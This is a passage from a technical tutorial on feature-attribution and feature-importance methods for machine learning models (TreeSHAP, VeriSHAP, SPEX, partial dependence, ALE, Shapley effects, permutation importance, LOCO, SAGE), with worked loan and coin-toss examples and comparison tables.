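The path-dependent version needs no background data. When the tree tests a hidden feature, this version follows both branches and weights them by the share of training instances that took each one. *Beyond TreeSHAP*, by Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, explains that a tree then breaks up into one rule per leaf. A leaf contributes its predicted value multiplied by one factor for each feature on the path to it. If the feature is hidden, the factor is the share of training instances that took this path at the feature's tests. If it is known, the factor is 1 if the instance passes those tests and 0 if it doesn't.

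This product makes the sum over coalitions manageable. Let wⱼ be the factor for feature j when it is hidden and aⱼ the factor when it is known. Multiplying out

(w₁ + a₁z)(w₂ + a₂z) ⋯ (w_d + a_d z)

for the d features on the path gives a polynomial in z, and the coefficient of zᵏ is the sum over all coalitions of k of these features. Features that aren't on the path can't change the leaf's share of the prediction, so they get 0 from it. A tree of depth 4 has at most four features on any path, even if the data have hundreds. Muschalik and colleagues describe a faster variant, Linear TreeSHAP, that uses such polynomials to calculate all the contributions in one pass through the tree. For an ensemble that adds up its trees, the contributions from the trees add up too.

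The interventional version uses background data and the marginal value function. It compares the instance x with one background instance w at a time. For a given leaf, suppose x passes the tests on a features where w fails, and w passes the tests on b features where x fails. If both fail the tests on some feature, no mixture of the two can reach the leaf. Otherwise a mixture reaches it only if all of the a features come from x and all of the b features come from w. When features join in random order, one of the a features completes this combination with probability

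(a − 1)! b! / (a + b)!

and its contribution from this leaf is that probability times the leaf's value. Each of the b features gets a negative contribution with a similar formula, because it breaks the combination when it joins. Averaging over the background instances gives the exact marginal contributions for that background sample, and the work grows in proportion to the number of leaves and background instances.

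The two versions can disagree even for a very small tree. Suppose a bank approves an applicant only if her income is high and her debts are low. Among 100 past applicants, 40 meet both conditions, 10 have only a high income, 30 have only low debts, and 20 meet neither condition. The bank could build its tree with income at the top or with debts at the top, and the decisions would be identical. For an applicant who meets both conditions, the contributions to approval are:

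| Method | High income | Low debts |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, income at the top | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Path-dependent, debts at the top | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Interventional, either tree | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Exact conditional value function | 0.41 | 0.19 |

The path-dependent contributions change with the layout of the tree, although the layout doesn't affect any decision. The path-dependent version uses proportions from the training data, so it resembles the conditional value function but doesn't match it. Van den Broeck and colleagues show that better programming can't fix this mismatch, because the problem TreeSHAP is meant to solve is #P-hard if the goal is the conditional expectation. The interventional version is therefore the safer choice for learning how the model responds to its inputs.

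### Provable bounds for neural networks

Neural networks have no such structure, so computing exact contributions for them used to require listing every coalition. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) presents VeriSHAP, a method that calculates guaranteed lower and upper limits for each contribution and narrows them step by step. It uses a technique from neural network verification, a field in which researchers try to prove that a network's output stays within certain limits for a whole range of inputs.

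VeriSHAP sorts coalitions into groups, such as all those that include feature 3 and leave out feature 7. For each group, it passes the group's range of inputs through the network layer by layer, which gives limits on the output and therefore on a feature's effect within the group. It multiplies these limits by the group's total weight in the Shapley formula and adds the results across groups. If the limits are still too far apart, it splits a group in two according to whether one more feature is included.

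In the OR example, learning the first input raises the expected output by 1/4 if the second is hidden and by 0 if it is known. The tightest limits that hold for all coalitions are 0 and 1/4. Splitting the coalitions by whether they include the second input gives two groups, each with a weight of 1/2 and no remaining uncertainty, so the contribution is ½ × 1/4 + ½ × 0 = 1/8.

The method saves time when a feature's effect is the same throughout a large group, because the group then needs no further splitting. For a linear model, it finishes in the first step. In one test, Boetius and colleagues divided an image of a handwritten digit into 64 patches, which form more than 10¹⁹ coalitions, and computed the exact contributions in 34 seconds. The network's output was constant across many of these coalitions.

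Tabular data were harder for VeriSHAP. With 100 background instances, the standard enumeration program was faster than VeriSHAP for up to 20 features but ran out of memory beyond that. VeriSHAP found exact contributions for up to 25 features, taking a median of 316 seconds for the largest of these data sets. On a sonar data set with 60 features, it took 13 seconds to narrow the limits on every contribution to within 10% of the network's output, but it couldn't reach 1% within ten minutes. With so many features, many contributions are likely to be smaller than 10% of the output, so limits this wide may not show whether a feature raised or lowered the prediction. VeriSHAP failed to find tight limits on three other data sets with fewer than 60 features.

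Computation time also depends on the type of network. On a mushroom data set, computing exact contributions took 25 seconds for a network with piecewise-linear units and 670 seconds for one with smooth tanh units.

Boetius and colleagues report that VeriSHAP was faster than KernelSHAP on two of three data sets, but their KernelSHAP times cover 100 runs, made to measure how much its estimates vary. A single run is much faster, so sampling is still the practical choice when a small error is acceptable.

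VeriSHAP may prove most useful for testing other methods. Researchers had mostly checked estimators on tree models or very small networks, where they could compute exact Shapley values. With exact values for larger networks, Boetius and colleagues confirmed that Leverage SHAP is more accurate than KernelSHAP. TreeMSR, a 2025 estimator that combines sampling with a regression, performed well on some data sets and badly on others. Its earlier results on tree models had not shown this variation.

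### Errors that more samples cannot correct

Sampling more coalitions brings an estimate closer to the Shapley value for one value function, but it can't show whether that function suits the reader's question. Musco and Witter state that their guarantee applies once the value function is fixed, and VeriSHAP's limits are exact only for the chosen value function and background data.

In the earlier example of two features that are always equal, IME's samples for the unused feature x₂ are all 0. Their variance is therefore 0, and a single sample estimates the marginal contribution exactly. But more samples would not bring the estimate any closer to the conditional contribution of 1/4, and the zero-width error bar would not show the difference between the two contributions.

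Sampling the background data introduces a separate error. If 100 instances represent a whole population of applicants, the average prediction and all the contributions depend partly on which 100 the analyst picked. A larger background sample reduces this error, but evaluating more coalitions against the same 100 instances does not. The analyst can check for it by repeating the calculation with a different background sample.

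### Texts and language models

Each word or word fragment in a text can count as a feature, so a prompt for a language model may have thousands of features. For 1,000 words, IME's worst case of 65,000 samples per word would take 130 million runs of the model. Leverage SHAP with ten coalitions per word would take 10,000 runs, which is feasible for a small model but requires a lot of computation for a large one. Treating whole sentences or paragraphs as features reduces the number of runs, but the explanation no longer shows the contributions of individual words.

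A word's effect also depends heavily on its context, which a list of single-word contributions doesn't show. Testing every combination directly is infeasible, since 1,000 words form about 500,000 pairs and 166 million triples. SPEX and its successor ProxySPEX, both from 2025, make the search feasible by assuming that interactions are sparse, meaning that only a few word combinations noticeably affect the output.

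SPEX runs the model on a designed set of prompts with some words masked. Each important combination of words leaves a recognisable pattern in the outputs, and SPEX works backwards from these patterns to the combinations, much as an error-correcting code recovers a damaged message. ProxySPEX also assumes that important large combinations usually contain smaller ones that matter, so it can fit boosted decision trees to the outputs for masked prompts and read the interactions from the trees. This takes far fewer runs of the language model than SPEX.

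Sparsity is plausible when an answer depends on a few facts in a long document, but less so when the task is to judge something like tone, to which hundreds of words may contribute together. ProxySPEX's second assumption can also fail. Suppose a sentence contains three negations, and masking any one of them always reverses the model's answer. Averaged over all the ways of masking the others, no single negation or pair has any effect; only the three together do. Trees that build up combinations one word at a time could easily miss this interaction.

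Both methods also depend on how the model responds to prompts with many words masked. Such prompts rarely resemble what users write, so the interactions found this way may differ from the ones that matter in ordinary text.

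## What do model-level methods measure?

IME, LIME and SHAP explain one prediction at a time. Other methods describe the model as a whole without first explaining single predictions. Some of these show the shape of a feature's effect, such as a predicted price that rises with floor area and then levels off, while others reduce the effect to one number for its size. They also differ in whether they use only the model's output or compare it with the true outcomes to measure the error.

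| | Looks at the output | Looks at the error |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of the effect | partial dependence, accumulated local effects | none of the methods below |
| Size of the effect | Shapley effects | permutation importance, leave-one-covariate-out, SAGE |

Both kinds of number in the bottom row go by the name "feature importance", but they can disagree completely about the same feature.

### The shape of a feature's effect

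The statistician Jerome Friedman introduced the partial dependence plot in 2001. To find the height of the curve at an income of 30,000, an analyst gives every instance in the data an income of 30,000, leaves its other values alone, and averages the predictions. Repeating this for other incomes traces the whole curve:

f_PD(xᵢ) = E[f(xᵢ, X_rest)]

This is the marginal value function v({i}), calculated for every value of the feature instead of just one.

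The textbook chapter *Explaining Models and Predictions* plots this curve for a random forest that predicts house prices in Ames, Iowa. The curve for the year of construction is mostly flat but rises modestly after about 1960. The chapter also draws a thin line for each of 500 houses, showing how its predicted price would change if the year were different. The partial dependence curve is the average of these lines. Like the averaged curves for the earlier interaction model, f = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 4x₁x₂ + 4, it can describe individual instances poorly.

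Correlated features cause a different problem, because the averaging uses combinations of values that never occur. *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016) gives an example in which a regression tree with 100 leaves was fitted to 200 instances. In these instances, x₁ and x₂ were nearly equal and the outcome was x₁ + x₂². For small values of x₁, the partial dependence curve was much too high because the average included the tree's predictions for a small x₁ with a large x₂. There were no data in that region, and the tree badly overestimated the outcome there.

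Apley repeated the test 50 times with neural networks and slightly noisy outcomes. The networks predicted almost as well as the noise allowed, yet many of their partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be useful. A model's accuracy on real data therefore doesn't guarantee that its partial dependence curves are right.

One remedy is to average only over instances that really have the value in question, which gives E[f(X) | Xᵢ = xᵢ], but this mixes the effects of correlated features. If x₂ always equals x₁, the curve for x₁ in Apley's example is x₁ + x₁², which includes the effect of x₂ as well as that of x₁.

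Apley proposed accumulated local effects (ALE) to avoid both problems, and published the method with Jingyu Zhu in 2020. ALE averages changes in the prediction instead of the predictions themselves:

f_ALE(xᵢ) = ∫ E[∂f/∂xᵢ | Xᵢ = z] dz − constant

The integral runs from the bottom of the feature's range up to xᵢ, and the constant makes the curve average zero over the data. In practice, the analyst divides the range into intervals. The model predicts each instance twice, once with xᵢ at the top of its interval and once with xᵢ at the bottom, while the other features keep their real values. The analyst averages the differences within each interval and adds up the averages from left to right. In Apley's example, x₂² is the same in both predictions, so it cancels and only the effect of x₁ remains. His ALE curves were close to the true effects for both the tree and the networks.

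ALE is also cheaper. It needs two predictions per instance, while a partial dependence curve with 50 points needs 50.

*Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) recommends partial dependence for independent inputs and ALE for correlated ones. This is sensible, but ALE can still use unrealistic inputs because it also changes one feature while holding the others fixed, although it makes smaller changes than partial dependence. If a feature has only two values, ALE's single interval covers the whole range, so ALE uses the same impossible combinations as partial dependence. Even when x₁ and x₂ are continuous and always equal, ALE gives x₁ a slope of 1 in f = x₁ and 11 in g = 11x₁ − 10x₂, although the two models agree on all real data.

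The two methods can also disagree when features both interact and correlate. Apley considers f = x₁x₂, where both features are standard normal with correlation ρ. The partial dependence curve for x₁ is flat, while the ALE curve is the parabola ρ(x₁² − 1)/2. (Apley's paper gives twice this, apparently because of an integration error.) The parabola shows that when ρ is close to 1, raising x₁ usually raises the prediction if x₁ is positive and lowers it if x₁ is negative. However, Apley considers it largely academic which curve is better, because no single-feature curve describes a strong interaction well. Both methods can also plot the joint effect of two features.

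A global surrogate describes the whole black box with a simpler model, such as a short decision tree, trained to imitate its predictions. It may imitate them poorly, and how closely it matches the black box is called its fidelity. For the interaction model above, the best linear surrogate is 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 4, which reproduces 71% of the variance in the output. In the surrogate, raising x₁ always raises the prediction, but in the interaction model it lowers the prediction for a quarter of the instances. Analysts should therefore report a surrogate's fidelity and check it separately for any group of instances that matters.

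### How much of the output a feature accounts for

Engineers who simulate physical systems often want to know which uncertain inputs cause most of the variation in a simulation's output. If the inputs are independent, they can use Sobol indices, which divide the variance of the output among single inputs and interactions. With dependent inputs there is no longer a unique way to divide it. In 2014 the statistician Art Owen proposed using the Shapley value instead, with the value function

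v(S) = Var(E[f(X) | X_S])

The value of a feature set S is the variance of the expected output as the features in S take different values. It is 0 when no features are known and equals the full variance of the output when all of them are. The resulting Shapley values, usually divided by the total variance, are called Shapley effects. According to *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2022), their two main advantages are that they are never negative and that they add up to 1 even when the inputs are dependent.

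For independent inputs, a feature's Shapley effect is its own Sobol index plus an equal share of each interaction it takes part in, as *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) explains. In the interaction model, x₁ alone accounts for a variance of 4/3, x₂ alone for 3, and their interaction for 16/9. Splitting the interaction equally gives Shapley effects of 36% for x₁ and 64% for x₂.

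*High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) points out that Shapley effects cannot distinguish interaction from dependence. Two small models with fair coins as features illustrate this. The first is the earlier model f = x₁, where the two coins are always equal. In the second, the coins are independent, and the model predicts 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Both features have a Shapley effect of 50% in both models, even though the first model ignores x₂ and the second needs both features to predict anything.

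Analysts sometimes use the standard deviation of the partial dependence curve as a simpler measure of importance. In the second model, both curves are flat at 1/2, so this measure is 0 for both features. Shapley effects are safer when a model may contain strong interactions.

### How much of the accuracy depends on a feature

Error-based measures need data with known outcomes. The best known is permutation importance, which Leo Breiman introduced for random forests in 2001 and Fisher, Rudin and Dominici generalised to other models in 2019. An analyst measures the model's error, shuffles one feature's values among the instances, and measures the error again. The importance is the increase:

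PFIᵢ = E[L(Y, f(X̃ᵢ, X_rest))] − E[L(Y, f(X))]

where Y is the true outcome, L is the loss (such as the squared error), and X̃ᵢ is the shuffled feature. The model stays the same throughout, so this is quick. But shuffling breaks the feature's connection with the other features as well as with the outcome, which creates unrealistic inputs.

Conditional permutation importance shuffles a feature while preserving its relationship with the other features. *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (2025) describes one way to do this, which is to predict the feature from all the others and then shuffle only the prediction errors. If the other features determine a feature completely, there are no errors to shuffle and its importance is 0.

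Leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO, instead trains a second model without the feature. The importance is the second model's error minus the original's:

LOCOᵢ = E[L(Y, f₋ᵢ(X_rest))] − E[L(Y, f(X))]

Retraining the model without a feature avoids unrealistic inputs, but it has to be repeated for every feature, and it gives low scores to features that others can replace. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) applied this approach to images of handwritten digits and got meaningless scores, because a retrained network performs almost as well without any single pixel.

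Covert and his co-authors proposed SAGE (Shapley Additive Global importancE) to account for every combination of features. Its value function is the reduction in error compared with always predicting the average:

v(S) = E[L(f_∅, Y)] − E[L(f_S(X_S), Y)]

Here f_S(x_S) is the expected prediction when only the features in S are known, and f_∅ is the average prediction. The Shapley values of this game add up to the model's total improvement over the average prediction. Like SHAP and the 2014 version of IME, SAGE is defined with the conditional distribution, but its algorithm draws the values of the unknown features from the marginal distribution.

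SAGE was tested by training new models on thousands of random subsets of features from five data sets and checking whether subsets with a higher total importance gave more accurate models. SAGE did well, but its correlation with accuracy was never more than about 0.003 above that of ordinary permutation importance, and it was slightly lower on a credit data set. On the digit images, SAGE was the best of the methods at picking out the most useful pixels. The extra computation may therefore be worthwhile when many features overlap, but the experiment gives little reason to prefer SAGE for a short table of applicant data.

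The same paper shows that SAGE values can help find a corrupted feature, which output-based measures cannot do. Covert and colleagues used a model that predicted the success of a bank's marketing calls, and deliberately shifted the code for the month by one in some of the test data. The model became less accurate, and the drop in the month's SAGE value identified the month as the cause.

### When output and error disagree

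Suppose the outcome Y is a fair coin toss, recorded as 0 or 1. The only feature, x₁, is another fair coin toss, independent of Y, and the model predicts f = x₁.

The output depends only on x₁. The average prediction is 1/2, so x₁ contributes +1/2 to every prediction of 1 and −1/2 to every prediction of 0. Its partial dependence curve rises from 0 to 1, and its Shapley effect is 100%.

The squared error is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one. The model is wrong half of the time, so its average error is 1/2. Shuffling x₁ replaces one coin toss that is unrelated to the outcome with another. About half of the individual predictions change, but the average error is still 1/2, so the permutation importance of x₁ is 0.

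LOCO and SAGE give a third answer. Without x₁, the best a model can do is always predict 1/2, which has a squared error of 1/4. The original model's error is 1/2, so both methods give x₁ an importance of −1/4. The negative sign shows that the model would do better without the feature. Permutation importance misses this because the shuffled model still predicts 0 or 1, never 1/2.

The table adds the two models from the discussion of Shapley effects, now with outcomes that they predict perfectly. It reports Shapley effects as variances rather than percentages so they can be compared with SAGE.

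| Measure | Irrelevant coin: x₁ | Two equal coins, f = x₁: x₁, x₂ | Exactly one coin is 1: x₁, x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley effect | 1/4 | 1/8, 1/8 | 1/8, 1/8 |
| Permutation importance | 0 | 1/2, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Conditional permutation importance | 0 | 0, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| LOCO | −1/4 | 0, 0 | 1/4, 1/4 |
| SAGE, conditional | −1/4 | 1/8, 1/8 | 1/8, 1/8 |
| SAGE, marginal | −1/4 | 1/4, 0 | 1/8, 1/8 |

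Each number answers a different question:

- The Shapley effect measures how much of the variation in the output a feature accounts for, whether or not the output is correct.
- Permutation importance measures how much worse the existing model would do if it received random values for the feature. The conditional version asks the same about random values that fit the other features.
- LOCO measures how much worse a new model would do without the feature.
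- SAGE measures the feature's share of the model's improvement over a constant prediction.

An auditor who wants to know what drives a model's decisions should use a measure of the model's output rather than permutation importance. If a bank's model based its loan decisions on an attribute unrelated to repayment, that attribute could still have a permutation importance of 0.

Conditional SAGE and Shapley effects agree in the last two columns because those models are perfect. Covert and colleagues show that the two measures coincide if the loss is the squared error and the model always predicts the true expected outcome. They also coincide if the analyst replaces the real outcome with the model's own output. The name "Shapley effects" can be ambiguous about which of these two it refers to. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) defines Shapley effects with Var(E[Y | X_S]) and describes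 them as a measure of predictive power. If Y is the real outcome, the irrelevant coin has a Shapley effect of 0 under this definition, instead of 100%.

### Which measure supports which claim

Scientists often use importance scores to learn about the world rather than about a model. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) explains when this is justified. It distinguishes between a feature that is informative about the outcome on its own and one that adds information when all the other features are known, and no single score can establish both. A doctor might want to know the first to find biomarkers related to a disease, and the second to decide whether a particular blood test is worth doing.

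| Claim about the feature | Result that supports it | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| informative on its own | a model with only this feature beats a constant prediction | both are the best possible predictions |
| informative on its own | permutation importance is not 0 | the feature is independent of the others, given the outcome |
| adds to all the others | conditional permutation importance is not 0 | the replacement values have the right distribution |
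| adds to all the others | LOCO is not 0 | both models are the best possible |
| adds to some subset of the others | conditional SAGE value is not 0 | the model is the best possible |

Conditional permutation importance stands out because it doesn't require a good model. If a feature adds no information about the outcome beyond the other features, replacing its value with one drawn from its distribution given those features leaves the relationship between inputs and outcome unchanged. The expected error then stays the same, however bad the model is. However, suitable replacement values are hard to generate.

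Ordinary permutation importance can be positive for a feature that is unrelated to the outcome. Ewald and colleagues found this in a simulation with 10,000 instances, where a linear model with interactions explained more than 99% of the variance. Two almost identical features had no connection to the outcome, but the fitted model contained the term 0.36x₁ − 0.36x₂. The two parts nearly cancel in the unshuffled data, but shuffling either feature stops them from cancelling and increases the error.

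A score of 0 is harder to interpret, because the model may have missed a relationship, and even the best possible model can ignore a relevant feature if using it doesn't lower the loss. For example, house prices in one district might have the same average as elsewhere but vary much more. A model that minimises squared error predicts only averages, so knowing the district doesn't help it. According to Ewald and colleagues, a score of 0 supports a claim of no relationship only for the best possible model under cross-entropy loss, which evaluates the whole predicted distribution. For permutation importance, the claim also requires independence assumptions.

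A score can also be close to 0 for a feature that directly affects the outcome. In the same simulation, the outcome is x₄ + x₅ + x₄x₅ plus noise, and x₃ is a close copy of x₄. Since x₄ enters the formula directly, it adds information to all the other features, although Ewald and colleagues state that only x₅ does. If the stated noise levels are standard deviations, as the model's error suggests, the LOCO score of x₄ would be about 0.02 and that of x₅ about 2.

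Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, regard these lower scores for correlated features as a fault of conditional measures, and propose an ALE-based importance measure to avoid it. It is a fault if the reader wants to know what the model relies on, but a doctor deciding whether to order another blood test should see a low score if the test is redundant.

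Importance scores are also a poor basis for choosing which features to keep. Sarpong and Commey warn against using a global Shapley score for this without further justification. In the example of the two equal coins, LOCO gives both coins a score of 0, but dropping both would ruin the model's predictions. Conditional SAGE gives both the same positive score, although one is enough.

### Is the importance larger than chance?

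All these scores are estimates from limited data. Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026), in *xplainfi*, an R package, distinguish three quantities an analyst might estimate. The first is a feature's importance to a single trained model. The second is its importance to a learning algorithm, averaged over the models the algorithm would produce from different training samples. The third is its importance to the best possible predictor, which nobody has, so analysts approximate it with the strongest model they can build.

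For a single trained model, an analyst can compare the errors with and without a feature on each test instance, and check whether the average difference is larger than chance would explain. The test set must be separate from the training data, because an overfitted model can make pure noise look important. The result applies only to that model.

For a learning algorithm, the analyst must retrain the model on several random subsets of the data. Because these subsets overlap, the scores vary less than they would with fresh data, and an ordinary t-test would understate the uncertainty. Burk and colleagues provide a corrected test and cite recommendations of 10 to 15 repetitions for permutation importance, or 25 when training on 90% of the data each time. They offer no confidence intervals for SAGE because it is unclear how often they would contain the true value.

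Testing whether a feature has zero importance is especially difficult. *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* explains that, for both LOCO and conditional permutation importance, the main source of random variation in the usual theory vanishes when the true importance is 0. Standard confidence intervals can therefore fail in the case being tested. One remedy is to estimate the two errors on separate parts of the data, but this leaves less data for each. *Semi-knockoffs* (2026) proposes a test of whether a feature adds information beyond the others, with guarantees that hold for finite samples.

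A larger test set doesn't correct for a poor model. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) shows that errors in LOCO and SAGE scores depend largely on how far the models, including those that use only some of the features, fall short of the best possible ones. As its title suggests, it is better to combine several models into a more accurate one and then measure importance than to average the scores of separate models.

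Testing many features produces false positives. If 20 features are all irrelevant and each test has a 5% error rate, on average one will appear important. Burk and colleagues recommend different corrections for different purposes. In exploratory work, limiting the expected share of false positives among the features identified as important is often enough. A study meant to confirm a specific claim should limit the chance of even one false positive, which makes it harder to detect features whose importance is real but small.

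## Do many instance-level explanations add up to a model-level one?

A complete set of IME or SHAP explanations describes the model in one sense, because it reproduces every prediction. The contributions in each explanation add up to the difference between that prediction and the average prediction. But nobody can read thousands of explanations, so analysts have to summarize them, and every summary loses some information.

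A plain average of a feature's contributions over all instances is useless as a model-level explanation. If the features are independent, this average is always 0, because contributions measure departures from the average prediction, so the positive ones cancel the negative ones. The main methods avoid this in four ways.

### Four ways to combine explanations

IME averages the contributions separately for each value q of feature i and plots this average, ψᵢ(q), against q. Štrumbelj and Kononenko drew these curves for a decision tree and a neural network trained on artificial data, in which the class depended on three numerical features and two others were irrelevant. The tree's curve for the first feature jumped from negative to positive at 0.5, the threshold in the true rule. The neural network was about as accurate, but its curve was smooth. The network also gave the irrelevant features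 a slight influence, which is a sign of overfitting.

The R package ExplainPrediction averages the positive and negative contributions of each feature value separately, because they would cancel if added together. Robnik-Šikonja shows the two averages as two bars. In his explanation of a random forest trained on the Titanic data, being male lowered one first-class passenger's predicted chance of survival, but the average bars show that it can raise the chance for other passengers.

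SHAP users usually take the mean absolute contribution, which ignores the sign:

Iᵢ = E[ |φᵢ(X)| ]

SHAP's summary plot has one row per feature, ordered by mean absolute contribution, and one dot per instance in each row. Each dot's horizontal position shows the contribution and its colour shows the feature's value, so a reader can see whether high values tend to raise or lower the prediction.

The mean absolute contribution favours features that matter a little in many instances over those that matter a lot in a few. In the earlier example of rare missed payments, a missed payment contributes −0.285 for 5% of applicants and a clean record contributes +0.015 for the rest, so the mean absolute contribution is 0.0285. Suppose income contributes +0.04 for half of the applicants and −0.04 for the other half. Its mean absolute contribution is 0.04, which ranks it above missed payments. Ranking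 by standard deviation puts missed payments first, with 0.065 against 0.04 for income. A bank that wants to know what usually moves its predictions might prefer to rank by mean absolute contribution, but that ranking would be a poor guide to what causes the largest drops.

SP-LIME (for "submodular pick"), introduced with LIME, shows a few complete explanations instead of an average. It first explains many instances and gives each feature an importance equal to the square root of the sum of its absolute weights over all these explanations. It then picks a small number of instances whose explanations together cover the features with the greatest total importance. An explanation covers every feature to which it gives a non-zero weight.

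For example, suppose LIME has explained three loan applications, using two features for each:

| Applicant | Income | Debts | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| C | 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Importance (square root of the sum) | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.63 |

If the reader has time for two explanations, SP-LIME could start with A, which covers 1.71. B would then add nothing, so SP-LIME would pick C next, which adds 0.63. Finding the best set exactly can take too long, so SP-LIME adds one instance at a time. This approach guarantees at least 63% of the best possible coverage.

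SP-LIME preserves the context of each contribution, and rare features have a good chance of appearing. But its coverage rule doesn't distinguish positive contributions from negative ones. Once SP-LIME has selected an applicant whose income raised the prediction, adding one whose income lowered it doesn't improve the coverage of income.

### IME's average is a partial dependence curve

IME's curves don't actually require any Shapley values if the features are independent. Štrumbelj and Kononenko prove this in the paper that introduced the curves. Their proof starts from the two predictions that IME's sampling procedure compares, given a random order of the features and a random background instance w:

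- f with the features before i taken from x, feature i set to q, and the remaining features taken from w
- f with the features before i taken from x, and feature i and the remaining features taken from w

The contribution of xᵢ = q is the average difference between these predictions. We then average this contribution over all instances x where xᵢ = q.

1. Because the features are independent, knowing that xᵢ = q says nothing about the other values of x. They follow the same distribution as in the whole population.
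2. Each mixed instance therefore combines values from two independent random draws. Mixing them breaks no relationships, since there are none, so the result z has the same distribution as an ordinary random instance.
3. The average difference is therefore E[f(z with zᵢ = q)] − E[f(z)].
4. This expression doesn't depend on which features came before i. Every order gives the same result, so averaging over the orders changes nothing.

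The result is

ψᵢ(q) = E[f(q, X_rest)] − E[f(X)]

The first term is the partial dependence curve, so IME's curve is that curve minus the average prediction. An analyst can estimate IME's curve by drawing random instances, setting feature i to q in each, and averaging the changes in the prediction.

This also explains why, in the earlier example, adding the interaction 4x₁x₂ to the model 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 4 changed the contributions of individual instances but not the averaged curves. The partial dependence curves are the same for both models because x₁ and x₂ each average 0. Averaging the Shapley values removes their treatment of interactions, which is what distinguishes them from simpler methods.

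The proof fails if the features depend on each other. Consider f = x₁x₂, where both features are standard normal with correlation ρ. If hidden values come from whole background instances, the marginal contribution of x₁ is (x₁x₂ − ρ)/2. Averaging this over real instances with the same x₁ gives ρ(x₁² − 1)/2, a parabola, while the shortcut formula gives the constant −ρ. Averaging contributions can therefore give a different curve from the formula when features are correlated. The parabola matches the accumulated local effects curve for this model, but averaged contributions don't match that curve in general.

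### What averaging does to exclusive-or

The loss is complete when a model consists only of an interaction, as in the earlier exclusive-or model, which predicts 1 if exactly one of two independent fair coins is 1. The average prediction is 1/2, even when one input is known. Each prediction is 1/2 above or below the average, and the two inputs share this difference equally.

| x₁ | x₂ | Prediction | φ₁ | φ₂ |
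|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1/4 | −1/4 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | +1/4 | +1/4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | +1/4 | +1/4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −1/4 | −1/4 |

The value x₁ = 1 contributes +1/4 in one instance and −1/4 in the other, so its average contribution is 0. The same holds for x₁ = 0 and for both values of x₂, so IME's curves are flat at 0, as they would be for a model that ignores both inputs.

| Summary for x₁ | Result |
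|---|---|
| Average contribution of either value (IME's curve) | 0 |
| Separate averages of positive and negative contributions | +1/4 and −1/4 |
| Mean absolute contribution | 1/4 |
| Standard deviation of the contributions | 1/4 |
| Standard deviation of IME's sampled differences | about 0.71 |

The positive and negative averages here each include only the instances whose contributions have that sign. Dividing by all instances with the same feature value would give +1/8 and −1/8. In SHAP's summary plot, each row would have one cluster of dots at −1/4 and another at +1/4, with both colours in each cluster. A reader could tell that x₁ matters and that its value alone doesn't determine the sign of its contribution, but not that x₂ is the reason.

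Either of the last two rows of the table could be the importance that IME's plots show as a grey line. Štrumbelj and Kononenko define it as the standard deviation of the sampled differences f(x with xᵢ = q) − f(x) when they derive the curve, but call it the standard deviation of the feature's contributions when they describe the plots.

For exclusive-or, the sampled difference is 0 when x₁ already has the value q, which happens half of the time. Otherwise the change reverses the prediction, so the difference is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The standard deviation of the sampled difference is therefore √(1/2), or about 0.71, while that of the contributions is only 1/4.

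Both definitions give the same number for an additive model, which may be why the discrepancy is easy to miss. They differ when features interact, because a sampled difference, like an EXPLAIN contribution, includes the whole interaction instead of only the feature's share. Either definition would show that the feature affects predictions despite its flat curve. But to compare importances across papers or programs, a reader needs to know which definition was used.

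### The terms beneath both levels

Both levels of explanation can be built from the same parts. The functional ANOVA decomposition, named after the statistical analysis of variance, writes a model as a sum of terms, one for each group of features:

f(x) = f_∅ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + … 

With independent features, f_∅ is the average prediction. The other terms, evaluated at one instance, are the interaction terms that IME calculates and then divides among the features.

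A contribution is therefore the sum of all terms that contain the feature, each divided by its number of features. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) derives this for three features from the Shapley formula:

φ₁ = f₁ + f₁₂/2 + f₁₃/2 + f₁₂₃/3

This gives a shorter proof of the result for IME's curves. When features are independent, every interaction term averages to 0 if we fix one of its features and average over the others. So if we average φ₁ over all instances with the same x₁, only f₁ remains, which is the partial dependence curve minus the average prediction.

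*Computing SHAP Efficiently Using Model Structure Information* (2023) uses the decomposition to save time. If the terms are known and each involves only a few features, the analyst can divide each term directly among its features. The computing time then depends on the number and size of the terms and doesn't double with every added feature.

If the features are independent, the model-level Shapley effects from the previous section divide the variances of these terms, σ²_S, in the same way. Before scaling by the total variance, each effect is

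Σ σ²_S / |S|, summed over all groups S that contain i

*On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (2016) shows that a feature's Shapley share of the output variance always lies between the variance of the feature's own term and the total variance of all terms that contain it. For exclusive-or, these limits are 0 and 1/4, and each input gets 1/8.

We might hope to get the same result by combining instance-level contributions, but the variance of the contributions is

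Var(φᵢ) = Σ σ²_S / |S|²

The denominator is squared because each contribution contains 1/|S| of the interaction, and variance squares this fraction. For exclusive-or, each input's contributions have a variance of 1/16, so the two variances add up to 1/8, half of the output's variance of 1/4. For the interaction model 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 4x₁x₂ + 4, they add up to about 5.2, compared with an output variance of 6.1. Dividing each prediction among the inputs and then taking the variance of the contributions therefore gives interactions less weight than dividing the variance of the whole model.

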